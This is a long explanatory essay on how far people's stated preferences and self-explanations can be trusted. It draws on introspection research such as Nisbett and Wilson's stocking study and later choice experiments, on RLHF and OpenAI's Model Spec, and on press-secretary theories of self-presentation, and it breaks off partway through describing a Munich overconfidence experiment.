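# Should what a person says they want speak for the whole person?

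## What does it mean for a person's words to speak for them?

A stated preference is what a person says they would rather have. Pollsters, doctors and market researchers have long collected stated preferences, and AI companies now depend on them too. They train chatbots on people's judgements of written answers, and users then tell the chatbots what they want done. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how far to trust such statements. A person may not know why she acted, may guess wrongly how she will feel, or may change her answer to suit the listener. But she may also know things about herself that nobody else can find out, and some of what she says about herself is a decision, which an outsider is in no position to correct.

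Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant that she wants to read in the evenings, but most nights she watches videos instead. She enjoys them less than she expected to, and she tells her friends that she reads. The assistant has her request and perhaps her viewing history, and it has to suggest something this evening.

### Five kinds of self-report

A self-report is anything a person says about their own mind. The woman could make at least five kinds, and each can go wrong in a different way.

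| Kind of self-report | What she might say | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of a past act | "I watched videos last night because I was tired." | Something else moved her, such as the next video starting by itself |
| Present feeling | "I'm bored with this one." | She is restless or sad, and mistakes it for boredom |
| Forecast | "One more will relax me." | She watches one more and is as tense as before |
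| Preference | "I'd rather read than watch videos." | She does not in fact rank reading higher |
| Commitment | "From tomorrow I'll read after dinner." | She does not mean it, or she breaks it |

A person who says "I want to read in the evenings" could be expressing a longing for the novel on her bedside table, a ranking of two ways to spend the time, a forecast that she will be glad of it afterwards, or a resolution. Which one she means affects how the assistant should respond. If she has stated a ranking, it should probably recommend books. If she has made a resolution, she might welcome a reminder at nine o'clock. If she has made a forecast, it could sensibly ask how her last evening of reading went.

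What she tells her friends is harder to classify. "I read in the evenings" is a claim about what she does, which a flatmate could check. She may also be conveying that she would like to be someone who reads, or would like her friends to think she is.

The five kinds also differ in how she could come to know them. Introspection means learning about one's own mind in a way that outside observers cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions that few philosophers of mind would reject: the process must aim at judgements about mental states, about one's own mind only, and about current or very recent states. Someone who learns from a mirror that she is angry has not introspected, because anybody else in the room could have learned it the same way.

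By that standard, she can know by introspection that she is bored with the video on the screen. But she cannot know by introspection alone why she picked up the phone last night, because that lies outside the narrow window of time. She has to rely on memory, and perhaps on her general ideas about why people pick up phones. Forecasts also fall outside the window. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a voter cannot know by introspection alone that she will feel depressed if her candidate loses in November, though she may know how she feels about the election today.

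Commitments raise another difficulty. Many philosophers hold that introspection detects a state that already exists, but a person who says "I'll read tonight" may be making up her mind as she speaks. The woman's preference for reading over videos may have existed long before she opened the assistant, or she may form it as she types, in which case psychologists call it a constructed preference.

People who doubt self-reports often picture the mind as a collection of subsystems, each a set of mental processes that does one job and may lack information held by the others. Early vision is a fairly uncontroversial example, since people see a face without access to the steps by which the brain gets from light on the retina to the image of a face. The processes that produce speech may also form a subsystem. If they get no information from whatever draws the woman's hand to the phone, she will have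 to explain why she reached for it without that information, and she may confabulate, meaning that she sincerely gives a false or ungrounded explanation. How often this happens is an empirical question. This view concerns where information goes within one person, so it does not require a separate inner person who does the talking.

### Evidence and authority

A person's words can speak for her as evidence of what she wants. She can also use them to exercise authority over what others do on her behalf, as she does when she signs a contract. When the woman says that she wants to read, the assistant may treat her statement as one piece of evidence, along with her viewing history. Or it may treat the statement as an instruction, which settles what the assistant should do whether or not it predicts how she will spend the evening.

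Even as evidence, her sentence allows two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that researchers can treat an answer to "what do you prefer?" as verbal behaviour, on a par with everything else the person does, or as an introspective report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. On the first reading, "I'd rather read" counts for no more than anything else she did on Tuesday, such as pressing play, but on the second it can outweigh many instances of pressing play, if she really has that access.

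If a person is a poor judge of her own wants, her words are weaker evidence of what she wants. If she is right only half the time about which of two options she wants, the assistant learns nothing from her statement. The authority of her words depends less on how well she knows herself. A vote still counts when the voter cannot explain it or explains it wrongly. In many legal systems, a competent adult's refusal of an operation is binding even if the surgeon thinks her reasons are confused.

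Evidence that people are unreliable about what they want can indirectly weaken their authority to decide. One common argument for letting people run their own lives is that they know their own interests best, and evidence against that premise weakens the argument. Another is that a person's life is her own and deciding about it is part of living it, so her right to decide doesn't depend on whether she is right. Psychology experiments that show people misjudging their interests therefore threaten the first argument much more than the second. Supporters of either argument can agree that a slip of the tongue, or a sentence mumbled half asleep, has no authority, because it expresses no decision. When a statement of want does amount to a decision is a separate question, which philosophers discuss under the name of avowal.

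AI companies draw on both ideas. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the company wants models to follow a chain of instructions from itself, developers and users, even where some people might disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. That is a reason based on authority, but the October 2026 revision also gives weight to evidence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer.

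*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revised document about a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it on reflection. The model may raise this possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. On this view, even an accurate prediction is only evidence of what the user would decide and does not have the authority of an actual decision.

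### What "want" could mean

Economists contrast stated preferences with revealed preferences, which are what people's choices imply they would rather have, given assumptions about how they choose. Both kinds of preference are comparisons. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) uses this to distinguish preference from desire, which has a single object. A person can simply desire a novel, but she prefers a novel to something else.

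In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the technique of inferring preferences from choices is still used. In its simplest form, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she has ever picked X when Y was also available. On Tuesday the woman had a novel and a phone within reach and picked up the phone, so by this method videos are at least as good as reading for her. If she never picks the novel when the phone is there, the method ranks videos strictly higher.

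When we infer her preference from her choice, we assume that she noticed both options and had true beliefs about them. If she thought she had left the novel at work, we can infer nothing about her preference for novels from Tuesday's choice.

Neither stated nor revealed preferences are guaranteed to speak for a person. According to the summary of older literature in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences emerge from behaviour shaped by context and trade-offs. *Recognising the importance of preference change* adds that people may answer dishonestly and that the phrasing of a question may sway them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on what AI systems should align with, objects that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any weight or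 authority over what an AI does. It argues that satisfying them is at most a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy.

Part of the trouble is that "what she wants" has several candidate meanings, and words and choices may bear on different ones.

- Pleasure: she wants whatever feels good while it lasts. The videos do worse here than she expects. Reading might do worse still, and nothing in the story rules that out.
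- Felt desire: she wants whatever pulls at her. At nine o'clock that is the phone.
- Judgement of value: she wants what she thinks better when she considers the matter, and she thinks an evening with a book is a better evening.
- Choice: she wants what she picks, which on most nights is videos.

If those are four different things, her words and her viewing history could both be accurate. "I'd rather read" may report her judgement, while the history records what she chose.

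A definition of preference based only on choice hides conflict between a person's desires. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, makes this criticism of economics and decision theory, which in effect treat a preference as a rule that maps situations to decisions. This lets economists model behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons, but it cannot represent the drug addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. It also leaves out whether people like what they pursue, although how strongly people are drawn to something can differ from how much they enjoy it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) focuses instead on judgements of value. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that preferences can therefore carry information about those values and stand in for them, but that AI developers should not make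 preferences themselves the target.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Some measure welfare by how far a person's wishes come true. Because wishes can be misinformed or self-defeating, these philosophers usually count only the preferences she would have after calm, clear and fully informed deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what those would be. Others measure welfare by a state of mind such as happiness, which an outsider can in principle assess. Critics say this view is paternalistic and too tolerant of arrangements that keep oppressed people content.

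People also want things for reasons that have little to do with their own good. The woman may want to finish the novel because she promised her sister she would. A theory that counts the promise among her preferences will explain her choices better but be a worse guide to her welfare.

### How an AI learns from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used way to teach a language model what people want. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 used people's comparisons to train agents for Atari games and robotics, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who applied the method to large language models in 2022. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They ask for comparisons because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people are inconsistent when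 they assign reward values directly. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula, converts the gap d between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of one point means about 73 percent, and a gap of two means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities best fit the recorded choices. In the last stage, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RL fine-tuning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

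Words dominate the data because every step of the method takes text as input. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as one that maps a written input and a written output to a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that learned helpfulness from comparisons covering general conversation, instruction following and reasoning tasks. The rater's verdict is also a stated preference, since somebody asked the rater which answer was better. It is much easier to collect than a record of how the advice worked out. In the woman's case, a rater who had never met her would read her request and compare, say, a plan for evening reading with a list of good videos. The rater would probably pick the plan, because she asked for it. The data wouldn't show what she did at nine o'clock or whether she enjoyed it.

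## How well do people know why they did what they did?

If the woman watched videos last night because she was tired, as she says, her assistant could suggest something easy to read. If she kept watching because of autoplay, the assistant would do better to suggest turning autoplay off. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested explanations like hers, usually by controlling something that affects people's behaviour and then asking them why they behaved as they did.

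### The stockings

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case that people often don't know why they did what they did in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by, in what looked like a consumer survey, which pair was the best quality and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

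The researchers found this effect by accident, while trying without success to manipulate the smell of the garments. They saw it again when 378 people judged four nightgowns that did differ. They were not sure why it occurred, but suggested that people were following a shopper's habit of waiting to choose until they had seen everything.

They also ran an experiment, reported separately in *The Halo Effect* (1977), in which students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. In one interview he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm interview found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Both groups denied that their opinion of the teacher had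 affected these ratings. Students who saw the cold interview thought instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

People also named causes that had made no difference. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Readers found the scene about equally moving with or without it, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

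We can't infer from these results how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to misjudge the causes of their behaviour. They admitted that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and that many they expected to have no effect did. Although they had designed the experiments, their predictions about the causes were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

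### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people can explain their behaviour fluently without observing its causes, because they apply theories about what usually causes what, most of which they share with others in their culture. Someone who says that she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may not have examined her enjoyment. She may instead have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that her worst enemies were not there. Her explanation may well be true, but a stranger could have given the same one.

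Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would influence their own judgements.

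Nisbett and Bellows correlated both sets of answers with the true effects. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For judgements of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects and the observers' guesses 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' accounts matched the true effects poorly, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories, which happened to be good ones for intelligence. They proposed that an accurate explanation is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation, and later researchers adopted this standard.

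The comparison is cruder than these figures suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five details. Each woman also read only one version of the file, so nobody could work out how the spilled coffee affected any particular reader. A woman might have described its effect on her correctly, but the researchers couldn't have known.

### Explaining a choice without access to its cause

A person can sincerely explain a choice without any access to what caused it. Some of the most striking evidence comes from people whose surgeons had treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so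 that his left hemisphere received only a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere only a snowy scene. When he then picked out related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. They asked him why, and he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga later called the left-hemisphere process that produces such explanations the "interpreter". The case doesn't show how often this happens in people whose hemispheres are connected.

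The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that all of us interpret ourselves in a similar way. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that people use a single mental faculty to understand both themselves and others. A person works out what a friend wants from what the friend says and does, and she works out what she wants herself from the same kind of evidence, plus some that only she has, such as her inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. In Carruthers's view she has no direct access to her own judgements and decisions, but she interprets the evidence so quickly that she does not notice doing it, and it seems to her that she knows them directly.

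Even if this theory is correct, a person would usually be right about why she acted, because she has far more evidence about herself than a stranger has. She would be wrong when that evidence misled her, and she would feel just as sure then as when she was right.

### Objections to the stocking study

In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in the same journal. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they objected to inappropriate statistical tests, missing definitions and an incorrect account of causality. They also reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They complained too that no evidence could refute the thesis, because a wrong explanation was taken to show that people lack introspection and a right one to show only that they hold a good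 theory. The comparison with observers partly answers this, since it would be evidence against the thesis if people explained themselves better than observers could.

Peter White, another psychologist, published what he called a refutation in 1980 and returned to the subject several times in the following decade. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite his work in arguing that the original experiments had serious problems of method and that people in later experiments predicted their own responses better than observers could.

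Newell and Shanks also take up Smith and Miller's argument that someone could end up with the right-hand stockings while judging only their quality. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the last. Because the pairs are identical, she switches every time and ends up with the one on the far right. She has compared quality throughout, so she is correct to say that she chose on quality and to deny that position was her reason. Newell and Shanks liken her to a woman who views apartments on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. To show that shoppers were unaware of what influenced their choice, the researchers would have had to find that shoppers denied comparing the pairs one after another, and nobody asked them about that.

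The argument supports only part of what the shoppers said. Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that people inspected the stockings from left to right, but people could do that without following this rule. A shopper who did follow it and said the fourth pair was sheerer was still wrong about the stockings. She probably did not realise that her way of comparing them favoured whichever pair came last.

Newell and Shanks concluded from their wider review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they examined. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that weak measures of awareness limit the evidence, but argued that the review understated the evidence that remained. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcomed the review's advice on method but rejected its general scepticism.

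In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (2015), the philosopher Constantine Sandis says he thinks the psychologists misunderstood what they were asking. He separates the considerations on which a person acts from whatever explains why those considerations appealed to her. He imagines a Professor Moody, who marks essays more harshly when he is in a bad mood and does not know it. Moody gives an essay a low grade because he thinks it lacks structure. His mood explains why he noticed the structure and why it bothered him, but he did not weigh his mood in choosing the grade. In the same way, the position of the stockings may explain why a shopper thought them smoother, while their supposed smoothness was her reason for choosing them. Sandis points out that BSE may be the reason for a cow's death, though it would be nonsense to call it the cow's reason for dying. He holds that people often don't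 know the background causes, but that no experiment has shown them to be systematically wrong about their reasons at the moment they act.

The stocking study cannot show whether Sandis is right about the shoppers, because the interviewer asked for reasons only after each person had chosen. A shopper may have chosen the right-hand pair because it seemed smooth, or she may have chosen it first and looked for merits afterwards, in which case smoothness was not her reason. Choice blindness experiments, in which people give reasons for an option they had rejected, suggest that people sometimes find their reasons afterwards. Sandis himself agrees with Carruthers that Nisbett and Wilson paid too much attention to mistakes about causes and too little to cases in which people invent the mental event they offer as the cause.

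The philosopher Renero (2025) argues in *Telling Just What We Know* that sceptics have tested introspection on the wrong target. A person who introspects on a decision attends to the process of deciding, which might include comparing two pairs and leaning towards one of them. Her failure to name what started or influenced that process is no evidence that she has misdescribed it. Renero calls confusing the process with its causes the fallacy of equivocal targets. A related fallacy, equivocal mechanisms, is treating introspection as if it were the same as reasoning about oneself or thinking back over the past.

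This argument defends introspection better than it defends people's explanations of what they did. A friend who asks "why did you buy those?" often wants to know the causes, and so does an AI company that hopes to predict the next purchase. If introspection doesn't reveal the causes, people who name them are relying on something else, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson claimed.

### A hundred choices between homes

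Much of this dispute concerns experiments in which researchers picked an unlikely influence and knew only its average effect. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead worked out how each person had chosen and compared this with the person's own account. They ran five studies with 1,144 people, in online samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender.

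In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes (in two studies) or two real films (in the other). A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing, which discouraged them from clicking through without reading. Those who chose films had to watch the trailer for one of their picks. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well each of three common shortcuts described what they had done.

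To find out how a person had in fact chosen, the researchers fitted mathematical models to her 100 choices. In the fullest model, she scores each home from 0 to 1 on every attribute, multiplies each score s by the weight w that she gives the attribute, and adds up the results:

value of a home = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

She then takes the home with the higher total. As a shortcut, she may look at only one attribute, or decide which attributes count and weight them equally. She may also note which home is better on each attribute without considering by how much. Each of the three ways of setting weights (graded, equal or all on one attribute) can go with either way of scoring, so there are six methods.

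The researchers can infer a person's method from their choices, as an example with two attributes shows. Say the larger home scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and the smaller one scores 0.3 and 0.9. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2 values the larger home at 0.415 and the smaller at 0.405, so they choose the larger. Someone who gives both a weight of 1 values them at 0.7 and 1.2, so they choose the smaller. Over 100 choices, enough of these differences accumulate to show the researchers which method and weights fit best.

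People's own accounts were a good match for the weights inferred from their choices. For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that best fitted her choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films.

Some participants had an easy task because they had relied on a single attribute, and anyone who then named it correctly scored a perfect 1. About half of those who chose between homes had relied on one attribute, but only 15 percent of those who chose films had. When the researchers left out everyone who had used a single attribute, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A person could also score well just by knowing which attributes she had ignored, so the researchers looked at only the three attributes that mattered most to each person. The averages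 were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

People were worse at describing their method as a whole. In the two studies of homes, 35 and 36 percent correctly said which shortcuts they had and had not used, and 47 percent did so for films. Guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time. Only 40 percent of participants used the full calculation. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone did, so they probably marked some accurate accounts as wrong.

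In the other two studies, the researchers ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each new participant all the choices that one original participant had made, and asked them to report that person's weights and method. They paid these observers according to their accuracy, whereas the original participants had earned nothing extra for being accurate. The observers still did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. For homes, the original participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did, and for films, five times as much.

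This is evidence of introspection by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard. It is not conclusive, because the participants may have had other private information. A woman who remembers turning down small apartments could infer that size matters to her without observing anything in her mind as she chooses. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their partner in age, race and similar respects did no better than other observers.

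Carruthers could accept the result too. A participant who heard herself think "too small" forty times had evidence that her observer lacked, and she could have interpreted it as she would interpret a friend's remarks. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people know what they are attending to. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that people know no more about their choices than an onlooker does, but much weaker evidence against the view that self-knowledge is a kind of interpretation. For someone who only needs to know whether to believe the report, its accuracy matters more than how the speaker arrived at it.

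The researchers also described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict its results. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three experts made. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts also predicted that 36 percent of participants would describe their whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

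Individual accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation must be noise, since nine attributes give only a rough estimate of any one person's accuracy. None of the researchers' measures reliably predicted accuracy, including attention, reasoning ability, experience and questionnaires about how well people understood themselves. An assistant therefore could not tell which users' explanations to trust by asking them how insightful they are.

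The conditions probably favoured accuracy. People seldom see a home as a table of nine labelled attributes, and seldom make a hundred similar choices in a row after being told to watch how they choose. The experiment also did not test the kind of influence Nisbett and Wilson studied. The researchers randomised each home's position and asked about attributes and shortcuts. A participant could have reported perfectly how much she cared about kitchens without knowing that she tended to pick whichever home she read about last.

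### Knowledge of Weights

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, obtained lower figures with a related method called Knowledge of Weights. Their participants made 14 choices, each between three options with six attributes, and then divided 100 percent among the attributes according to how much they thought each had affected their decisions. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each person valued every level of each attribute. They measured an attribute's influence by the gap in value between its best and worst levels, then divided that gap by the sum of all six gaps to get the attribute's weight. If the gap for commuting time is 3 and all six gaps add up to 12, commuting time has a weight of 25 percent.

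Cash and Oppenheimer found that the weights people stated correlated at about 0.5 with the weights their choices revealed for homes, jobs, colleges and people to date, and at 0.39 for pop songs. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for rented homes, because Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine stated weights with the nine that person's choices revealed, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared stated and revealed weights across people, one attribute at a time.

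Measurement error also limits how high the correlation can go. To estimate this limit, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated participants who chose exactly according to their stated weights. The simulated participants' correlations were only 0.59 to 0.65 for homes, jobs, colleges and dating. Real people's correlations were significantly lower only for homes, though on two other measures they did worse than the simulated participants in all four cases.

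Stated weights were also useful for prediction. In a study of home buying, 239 people did the whole task twice, a day or two apart. Weights inferred from their choices on one occasion predicted about 83 percent of their choices on the other. Stated weights predicted about 81 percent. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Asking people what had mattered to them was nearly as informative as analysing their choices, although having just made 14 choices may have helped them answer more accurately.

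The same researchers were more pessimistic about school choice. Policies that let parents choose a school assume that parents know what they value in one. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) tested this in four studies and found average correlations between 0.34 and 0.54 between the weights people stated and those their choices revealed. In one study, 191 people scored 0.52, against 0.79 for simulated people with perfect self-knowledge. Parents did no better than others. The paper concludes that parents are likely to look for the wrong information and choose worse schools as a result. The figures show a real gap in self-knowledge, but stated and revealed weights still favored the same school about four times in five.

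People who know how much weight they give each factor in a choice will not necessarily enjoy what they choose. In the song study, people picked one of three songs from written descriptions and later listened to all three. Only 40 percent gave their highest rating to the song they had picked. Among the rest, those who better understood how they had weighed the factors tended to miss out on slightly less enjoyment.

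### When an explanation is likely to be right

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own actions and feelings accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and when few other plausible causes compete with it. For example, someone whom a stranger has just punched can correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. The table lists the main circumstances that they thought would affect accuracy.

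| Circumstance | Explanations should be better when | Explanations should be worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The person answers at once | She answers later and has forgotten the cause |
| Type of cause | It is a feature of the thing she is judging | It is the order, position or setting in which she met it |
| Plausibility | Her culture links cause and effect, as with good grades and intelligence | The link seems odd, as when expecting to meet someone makes her more likeable |
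| Size | Cause and effect seem in proportion | A small cause has a large effect, as when a hot room keeps her awake |
| Presence | Something happened, such as an insult | Something failed to happen, such as a greeting |
| Training | She has learned explicit rules and gets feedback, like a car mechanic | She rarely finds out whether her explanation was right |

Nisbett and Wilson offered much of this as conjecture. The experiment with the job applicant supports their claim about plausibility. The high accuracy that Morris and colleagues found for attributes such as size fits their claim about the type of cause, since those attributes were on the screen and obviously relevant. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the accuracy of trained people to memory of the rules rather than to introspection, but a customer who asks a mechanic why he suspects the carburettor will not mind whether he is remembering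 or introspecting.

Paying attention may help as well. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might give accurate reports if researchers coached them or interrupted them in the middle of a decision. Morris and colleagues told all their participants to attend to how they chose, so they had no comparison group. They propose testing whether guided attention improves accuracy.

People's confidence in their explanations is a poor guide to how accurate those explanations are. In the Knowledge of Weights studies, people's average confidence in their stated weights was about 80 out of 100 in every domain, including songs, where those weights were least accurate. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted something like this, because they thought people feel certain when a cause is prominent and plausible, whether or not it had any effect.

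How people are asked matters too. Newell and Shanks recommend asking as soon as possible after the decision, with the same cues in view, about the information the person was actually using. They also warn against questions that invite a socially desirable answer.

The woman's explanation of last night deserves some doubt, even if she isn't trying to flatter herself, because tiredness is a familiar and plausible reason for watching videos, while autoplay is a small cause that is easy to overlook. She is probably more accurate about what she looks for in a novel, especially if the assistant asks right after she has chosen one.

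## Does the part of the mind that speaks try to make the person look good?

The claim that people's accounts of themselves tend to be flattering is separate from Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people often have to guess why they acted. A guess could make someone look worse as easily as better. The woman who says she watched videos because she was tired might have said she was lazy. And a person can give a flattering account without guessing, as when she knows why she skipped a friend's party but gives a more flattering reason.

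Random errors in self-reports tend to cancel out when averaged over many people or occasions. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, but someone who knows its direction and size can correct for it.

### The press-secretary hypothesis

The psychologists Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis combined the two claims in 2007, and Kurzban developed them in a 2010 book, *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*. They start from the view that the mind is a collection of subsystems. In the book, Kurzban asks readers to imagine an organism in which a single system produces both words and actions. Its words would match its deeds because both would have the same cause. Kurzban argues that people are not like this, and that it is a mistake to look for a single self behind everything a person says and does.

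Kurzban and Aktipis proposed that some subsystems of the mind specialise in influencing what other people believe about the person's traits, abilities and prospects. These subsystems hold information that helps make a good impression, while others may hold more accurate information that never reaches them. What the person says has to be plausible, since a boast that listeners see through gains her nothing, but it need not be true or consistent with everything else in her mind. Kurzban compares these subsystems to a government press secretary, who has to defend decisions she did not make and may not know the real reasons for them.

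A press secretary can sometimes do her job better by staying ignorant. In the television series *The West Wing*, the president hides an illness, and his press secretary is careful to ask whether there is anything about his health that she needs to know, rather than anything she should know. As long as she does not know about the illness, she can sincerely deny it. According to the hypothesis, ignorance has the same advantage within one person. If the processes that produce the woman's speech get little information about how often she picks up her phone, she can tell her friends, without lying, that she reads. Discussing the book with Italia (2025) in *Podcast #300*, Kurzban argues that natural selection favoured minds in which embarrassing information tends not to reach speech. He rejects the idea of a little man in the head who decides what to conceal.

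### Related theories

In the 1970s the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves because it helps them to deceive others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the theory at length in 2011. A liar may fidget or hesitate, has to keep two stories in mind, and risks punishment if she is caught. A person who believes her own false story doesn't show those signs of lying, has only one story to remember, and can plead an honest mistake if someone discovers it is false. Kurzban agrees about the social benefits but dislikes the term "self-deception", because he thinks there is no single self to deceive or be deceived.

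In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a similar argument about morality, proposing that people usually reach a moral verdict by quick intuition and reason about it afterwards, largely to persuade others. In one of his experiments, students read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most said this was wrong, and many still said so after the interviewer had answered every reason they gave. In 2015 the psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people who read the story did not believe the sex was harmless, so some of Haidt's students may still have had a reason for their verdict.

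Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two cognitive scientists, argued in 2011 that people evolved the ability to reason in order to produce arguments and evaluate other people's. People therefore look mainly for arguments on their own side and leave listeners to find the flaws. Someone who has thought of ten arguments for her position and two against it will probably find it convincing. On this account, she persuades herself as a by-product of preparing to persuade others, and need not gain anything from believing her own case.

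In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson applied the idea of hidden motives to whole institutions. For example, they argued that families buy so much medical care partly to show they care about the patient, though the families would say they buy it for the patient's health. Simler and Hanson think people hide such motives from themselves because this makes the motives easier to hide from others.

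### What would tell bias from ignorance

Suppose researchers count how many evenings a hundred people spend reading, and later ask each person for their number. Some will say too many and others too few if they have just forgotten, but most of the errors will be too high if people are biased in their own favour.

Even then, a sensible guess can look like a flattering one. Someone who usually reads three evenings a week and cannot remember last week might reasonably answer "three" when the truth is one. To rule this out, researchers need to look at people who read more than usual, such as someone who usually reads three evenings but read five last week. If she guesses from habit, she will say "three" and understate her reading. If only people who fell below their usual number answer wrongly, guessing from habit cannot explain their errors.

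The press-secretary hypothesis and Trivers's theory also predict that the bias will grow when people have someone to persuade. If the bias only made people feel better, it would not depend on having an audience. Researchers testing this have to ask people for their beliefs in private and pay them for accuracy, because a person who boasts in public may not believe the boast.

### Overconfidence before an interview

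Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this in Munich. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in anonymous groups of four. They then told half of the participants that they could earn €15 later by convincing others, acting as employers, that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that made honest answers the most profitable. Since exactly half were in the top two, accurate estimates would have averaged 50 percent.

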